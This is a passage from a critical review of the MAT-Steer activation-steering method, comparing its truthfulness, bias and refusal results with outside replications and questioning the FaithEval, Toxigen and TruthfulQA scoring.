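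Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as robustness against misleading information. They cite as evidence the tokens that MAT-Steer steered most. One passage claimed that leaves grow at the top of trees to collect water. The most heavily steered tokens in it included "water" and "management", and the steered model answered "to capture sunlight".

But FaithEval rewards a model for following the passage even when the passage is wrong. Ming and colleagues tell the model to use only the passage, and they count the answer the passage supports as correct, so the correct answer about the branch is "wood is magnetic". *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a separate platform for testing model safety, interprets FaithEval the same way. A model that ignores the passage and answers from common sense does badly. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the original questions right without passages, but 47.5% on FaithEval's version.

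The paper's examples are inconsistent on this point. In the one about the branch, Nguyen and colleagues mark "wood is magnetic" as correct, as the benchmark does. In the other two, they mark the common-sense answer as correct: sunlight for the leaves, and a satellite rather than a compass for mapping US terrain.

If the team scored the model with FaithEval's own labels, MAT-Steer made it more likely to accept a false passage. That would be useful in a system that has to answer from supplied documents, but it isn't resistance to misinformation. It would also be a surprising effect of steering for truthfulness, since Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making models more factual can make them less faithful to the context. If the team reversed the labels, the result fits their interpretation, but the score isn't comparable with other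 published FaithEval scores.

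## Do the results hold up in other researchers' tests?

Two groups ran MAT-Steer as a baseline, and a third tried to replicate the question-answering experiments. MAT-Steer usually improved on the unsteered model in these tests, but mostly by less than in the original paper, and simpler methods sometimes beat it. All three were presenting competing methods, so their comparisons need the same scrutiny as the original ones.

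### Truthfulness, bias and refusal

The broadest outside test is in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Xinyan Jiang and colleagues, last revised in April 2026. It introduces MSRS and compares it with MAT-Steer on three models, averaging three runs for each result. Its other baselines include contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds ordinary mean-difference vectors with no gate. The table shows MC2 on TruthfulQA, accuracy on BBQ and the refusal rate on harmful requests, all in percent.

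| Model | Method | MC2 | BBQ | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Unsteered | 45.63 | 60.8 | 49.1 |
| | ITI | 54.29 | 61.2 | 28.0 |
| | CAA | 47.55 | 62.9 | 49.3 |
| | MAT-Steer | 49.67 | 62.2 | 42.0 |
| | MSRS | 56.32 | 64.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Unsteered | 45.41 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| | CAA | 47.25 | 63.5 | 40.4 |
| | MAT-Steer | 49.51 | 64.1 | 42.9 |
| | MSRS | 53.27 | 64.2 | 44.5 |
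| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Unsteered | 36.54 | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| | CAA | 52.05 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| | MAT-Steer | 48.38 | 63.1 | 64.4 |
| | MSRS | 52.62 | 64.4 | 69.3 |

MAT-Steer raised both MC2 and BBQ scores on every model, so the basic claim that it can improve truthfulness and reduce bias together holds up. But most of the gains were smaller than in the original paper, where MC2 rose by 10 to 12 points and BBQ by 6 to 9. Here MC2 rose by about 4 points on two models and 12 on Mistral, while BBQ rose by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. The BBQ scores had standard deviations of about one point across runs, so those gains may be little more than noise.

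The ranking of the methods also changed. Nguyen and colleagues found that MAT-Steer beat ITI on their Llama chat model by almost 10 points of MC2, the total probability a model gives to true answers. But on Llama 3, ITI beat MAT-Steer by 4.6 points. On Mistral, CAA did better than MAT-Steer on all three measures. MAT-Steer did best on Qwen2, where it beat every baseline on MC2 and BBQ. Even there, it raised MC2 but lowered MC1, the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct answer first, from 26.4% to 23.1%.

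Refusing harmful requests can conflict with following instructions. Jiang and colleagues measured instruction following as a win rate against an older OpenAI model. On Llama 3, MAT-Steer raised the win rate only from 12% to 14%, and refusals of harmful requests fell by 7 points. CAA raised the win rate to 29% without reducing refusals. ITI reduced refusals far more than MAT-Steer did, but Jiang and colleagues ran it only on Llama 3. On Qwen2 and Mistral, MAT-Steer increased both refusals and the win rate, so the method doesn't always cause the trade-off seen on Llama 3.

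These numbers warrant caution. Jiang and colleagues searched for the best layer and loss weights for MSRS on each model or on validation data, but they don't say how they tuned MAT-Steer, so the comparison may have favored MSRS. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison had the same weakness, which may have favored MAT-Steer. The MSRS paper also gives two MC2 scores for unsteered Llama 3, 45.63% in the main table and 48.43% in an appendix table. Using the higher score would cut MAT-Steer's gain from 4.0 points to 1.2. Another table, on the effect of MSRS's size, lists the unsteered model's scores as those of the smallest version of MSRS.

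MSRS first finds a subspace, a small set of directions, that accounts for most of what the attributes' average activations have in common. It then removes that shared part and finds a separate subspace for each attribute, at right angles to the others. A small network sets how strongly to edit along each part, much like MAT-Steer's gates. Unlike MAT-Steer, MSRS also trains on the model's text output, so its lead can't be credited to the shared subspace alone.

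### Personality traits and writing

Ghasemi and colleagues tested MAT-Steer on a very different task. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward two or three personality traits at once, from a set that included deception, humour and empathy, and had GPT-4o mini rate each trait in the model's responses from 0 to 10. MAT-Steer barely changed the responses:

| Method | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|
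| Unsteered | 1.42 | 1.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| K-Steering | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| CAA | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| ORBIT | 3.08 | 3.46 |

K-Steering, a 2025 method by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues, replaces fixed vectors with a classifier. It trains a small neural network to recognise the attributes from an activation, then calculates which change to the activation would raise the network's scores for the desired ones. The change can therefore point in a different direction for each token, which a MAT-Steer vector can't do. This requires an extra calculation back through the classifier for every token, and in this test the added flexibility brought no clear benefit over MAT-Steer.

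ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues' own method, requires no training. It measures how far an activation points along each attribute's direction, and its gate for an attribute is

g = max(0, −s)

where s is that measurement. A token that already points toward the attribute gets a gate of exactly 0. For the other tokens, the gates set a combined target direction, and ORBIT rotates the part of the activation that lies in the attributes' joint subspace to face it. Rotation keeps the length the same, and everything outside the subspace stays as it was. This avoids a side effect of MAT-Steer's rescaling, which shrinks unrelated parts of the activation. One can also add or drop an attribute without retraining, while MAT-Steer learns its vectors and gates for a fixed set.

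The size of ORBIT's lead may have more to do with how much each method intervenes. ORBIT edits activations at two points in every layer as the model writes each token. MAT-Steer, as Nguyen and colleagues designed it, edits activations in only one layer and only for the user's prompt. MAT-Steer's strength in this test may also have been too low. Ghasemi and colleagues gave CAA and K-Steering the largest strength that kept the text coherent, but they describe no such calibration for MAT-Steer. With two traits, MAT-Steer's coherence score was 97.8 out of 100, within 0.1 of the unsteered model's, while CAA's was 92.1. A higher strength might therefore have moved the traits further while keeping the text coherent.

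Their second comparison was closer to the original experiments. Using MAT-Steer's released code, they trained it on 500 positive and 500 negative HelpSteer responses per attribute and steered Llama 3 8B Instruct toward helpful, coherent and concise answers. This time they calibrated the steering strength, using 48 prompts. ORBIT still scored higher on helpfulness and coherence, and its answers were shorter. They applied MAT-Steer at the layer the original paper used for Llama 3.1, which may not be the best layer for Llama 3.

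### The replication that didn't match

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to repeat the MAT-Steer experiments on TruthfulQA, Toxigen and BBQ in 2026, but report that they couldn't fully reproduce the data split or adapt the released code. They therefore didn't run MAT-Steer, and compared its published scores with their own results for other methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The two sets of scores have very different starting points. On Toxigen, Ogasawara and colleagues' unsteered model scored 89.0%, while the base model in the MAT-Steer paper scored 48.1%. The choice of model explains little of this gap, since Nguyen and colleagues' chat version scored only 49.97%.

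The test format is a better explanation for the gap. Ogasawara and colleagues took texts that people had rated for toxicity, discarded those with middling ratings, and paired each clearly harmless text with a clearly toxic one. The model then chose between the two texts, labelled A and B. Comparing two clear cases is much easier than judging one statement alone, which is what the usual version of Toxigen requires. Nguyen and colleagues' format is unclear, so we can't calculate how much of the gap comes from each difference.

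The other two tests also differ. For TruthfulQA, Ogasawara and colleagues asked the model to choose between one true and one false answer and counted correct choices instead of computing MC2. For BBQ, they kept the correct answer and one of the two wrong ones, so random guessing scores 50% instead of 33%. They say they used the same scoring code, but scores from their two-choice tests aren't comparable with MC2. So their results neither confirm nor refute MAT-Steer's gains.

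Their experiments do supply a comparison that the original paper lacked: adding up separately learned vectors. These are their scores in percent, with all three attributes steered toward the desired side:

| Method | BBQ | Toxigen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Added vectors, standard strength | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Added vectors, calibrated strength | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
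| Parameterized steering | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Parameterized steering, orthogonalized | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Adding the vectors at standard strength made the model no better than a coin flip. Ogasawara and colleagues calibrated the strength by finding the range over which each vector has a steady effect and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1. This recovered much of the lost performance, but all three scores were still at or below the unsteered model's. These results support Nguyen and colleagues' argument that simple addition is a poor way to combine attributes. But without scores for each vector on its own, we can't tell how much of the harm came from conflict between vectors and how much from weak vectors or excessive strength.

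Parameterized steering, which did best, sets an activation's position along a vector instead of pushing every activation by the same amount:

f(a) = a + (u·(p − a))u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and p is the average positive activation. Suppose the helpfulness direction is the first number in each activation, and that number averages 4 in helpful responses. A token at 2 moves up to 4, one at 4 stays there, and one at 6 moves back to 4. The formula addresses the overcorrection that MAT-Steer's gate is meant to prevent, without needing a trained gate. But unlike a gate, it applies the same rule to tokens such as "the" that may have no bearing on the attribute.

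### Does exact orthogonality help?

Orthogonalizing made parameterized steering slightly worse on all three benchmarks. Every score in the table is a multiple of half a point, so each test probably had about 200 questions. With so few, the drops of 2.5 points on BBQ and 1 point on Toxigen could easily be chance, though the 5.5-point drop on TruthfulQA is less likely to be. Orthogonalizing may not have helped because these three attributes conflict so little.

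The result doesn't directly test MAT-Steer's orthogonality penalty, which changes the vectors themselves. Ogasawara and colleagues keep the vectors but change the coordinates, describing each activation by how much of each vector it contains. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, and the activation (3.2, 1.6) contains two of each. Raising the amount of the first vector to four gives (5.2, 1.6), which still contains two of the second.

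In these coordinates, one can set the attributes in any order, and setting one doesn't change the setting of another. But the vectors still overlap in the model's own space. In the example, the activation's orthogonal projection onto the second vector rises from 3.2 to 4.4. If later layers respond to that projection, changing the first attribute will still affect the second.

The method helps more when attributes overlap strongly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the vectors for power-seeking and for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how far steering could move the model's preference for answers that matched one trait while the other was held at +1. Making the vectors orthogonal widened this range from 0.72 to 2.57 for coordination but narrowed it from 4.21 to 3.75 for power-seeking. Across ten pairings of strongly related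 traits, the average range rose from 3.04 to 3.51 when the other trait was held at +1 and didn't change when it was held at −1.

Parameterized steering without orthogonalization did best on the three benchmarks, but it had almost no effect on written answers when the traits were related. It moved GPT-5 mini's average rating of the traits, on a scale from 0 to 10, by less than 0.2 points, possibly because setting the second of two overlapping traits largely undoes the first. With orthogonalization, it moved the rating by 2.2 to 3.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.8 for added vectors. This advantage over added vectors was less consistent on the newer Qwen3 8B, where the orthogonalized method had a wider range in multiple-choice tests with the second trait at −1 but a narrower one at +1.

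The MSRS experiments also suggest that separating attributes helps most where they conflict. On Llama 3, training all attributes in a shared subspace gave a refusal rate of 45.1% and an instruction-following win rate of 30%. Giving each attribute its own subspace raised these to 52.9% and 36%, while the BBQ score stayed at 63.7%. MSRS's learned weighting may account for part of the gain, since the shared-subspace version didn't separate attributes in the same way.

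Separate subspaces didn't remove interference as the number of attributes grew. Jiang and colleagues trained MSRS on up to ten attributes and got the best average results with two or three. With all ten, BBQ accuracy was 59.2%, below the unsteered model's 60.8%, and the instruction-following win rate fell from 12% to 8%. They say the results declined because attributes such as refusal and style dominated the shared subspace. MAT-Steer has no shared subspace, and the MAT-Steer paper reports tests of at most five attributes on HelpSteer, so it is unclear whether its results would decline in the same way.

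### Can the benchmarks tell truth from style?

All of these comparisons are valid only if a higher score means a better model, which is questionable for both Toxigen and TruthfulQA. If the Toxigen task is to judge whether a statement is hateful, a model that always answers "no" gets a score equal to the share of harmless statements in the test. If that share were 57.59%, such a model would match MAT-Steer's score on Llama 3.1. Nguyen and colleagues report neither this share nor how often the steered model gave each answer. Their three unsteered models all scored between 48% and 52%, so steering could have raised the score partly by making one answer more likely regardless of the statement.

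Ogasawara and colleagues' version avoids this problem by assigning the letters A and B at random, so a model that always picks the same letter scores about 50%. To score 89%, a model must distinguish the texts, although it may do so from tone as well as meaning.

TruthfulQA has a subtler weakness, which is that a classifier can often identify its true answers without reading the questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging by the Cover*, using the benchmark's newer two-choice version, with 790 pairs of answers. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer's wording, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. The classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, and 62.5% without the count of negations.

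Negation is informative because the questions are about common misconceptions, which are often correctly answered with a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that such answers are appropriate. But a steering vector learned from true and false answers may partly capture a preference for denials and hedges. A model steered with it could score higher on TruthfulQA without being better at telling true claims from false ones, and it might wrongly deny true claims.

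The 68.9% figure applies most directly to Ogasawara and colleagues' test, which also pairs one true answer with one false one. It is higher than the 63.0% their model scored without steering, though the pairs aren't identical. Steering raised that model's score to as much as 84.0%, so wording alone, at least as these six features capture it, probably can't explain the whole score. MC2 uses the same kind of answers but isn't a two-way choice, so the size of wording's effect on MAT-Steer's scores is unknown.

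Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set of 476 pairs, after removing the pairs that most reinforced these cues. The same six features barely separate the true answers from the false ones in this set. None of the published MAT-Steer scores come from it.
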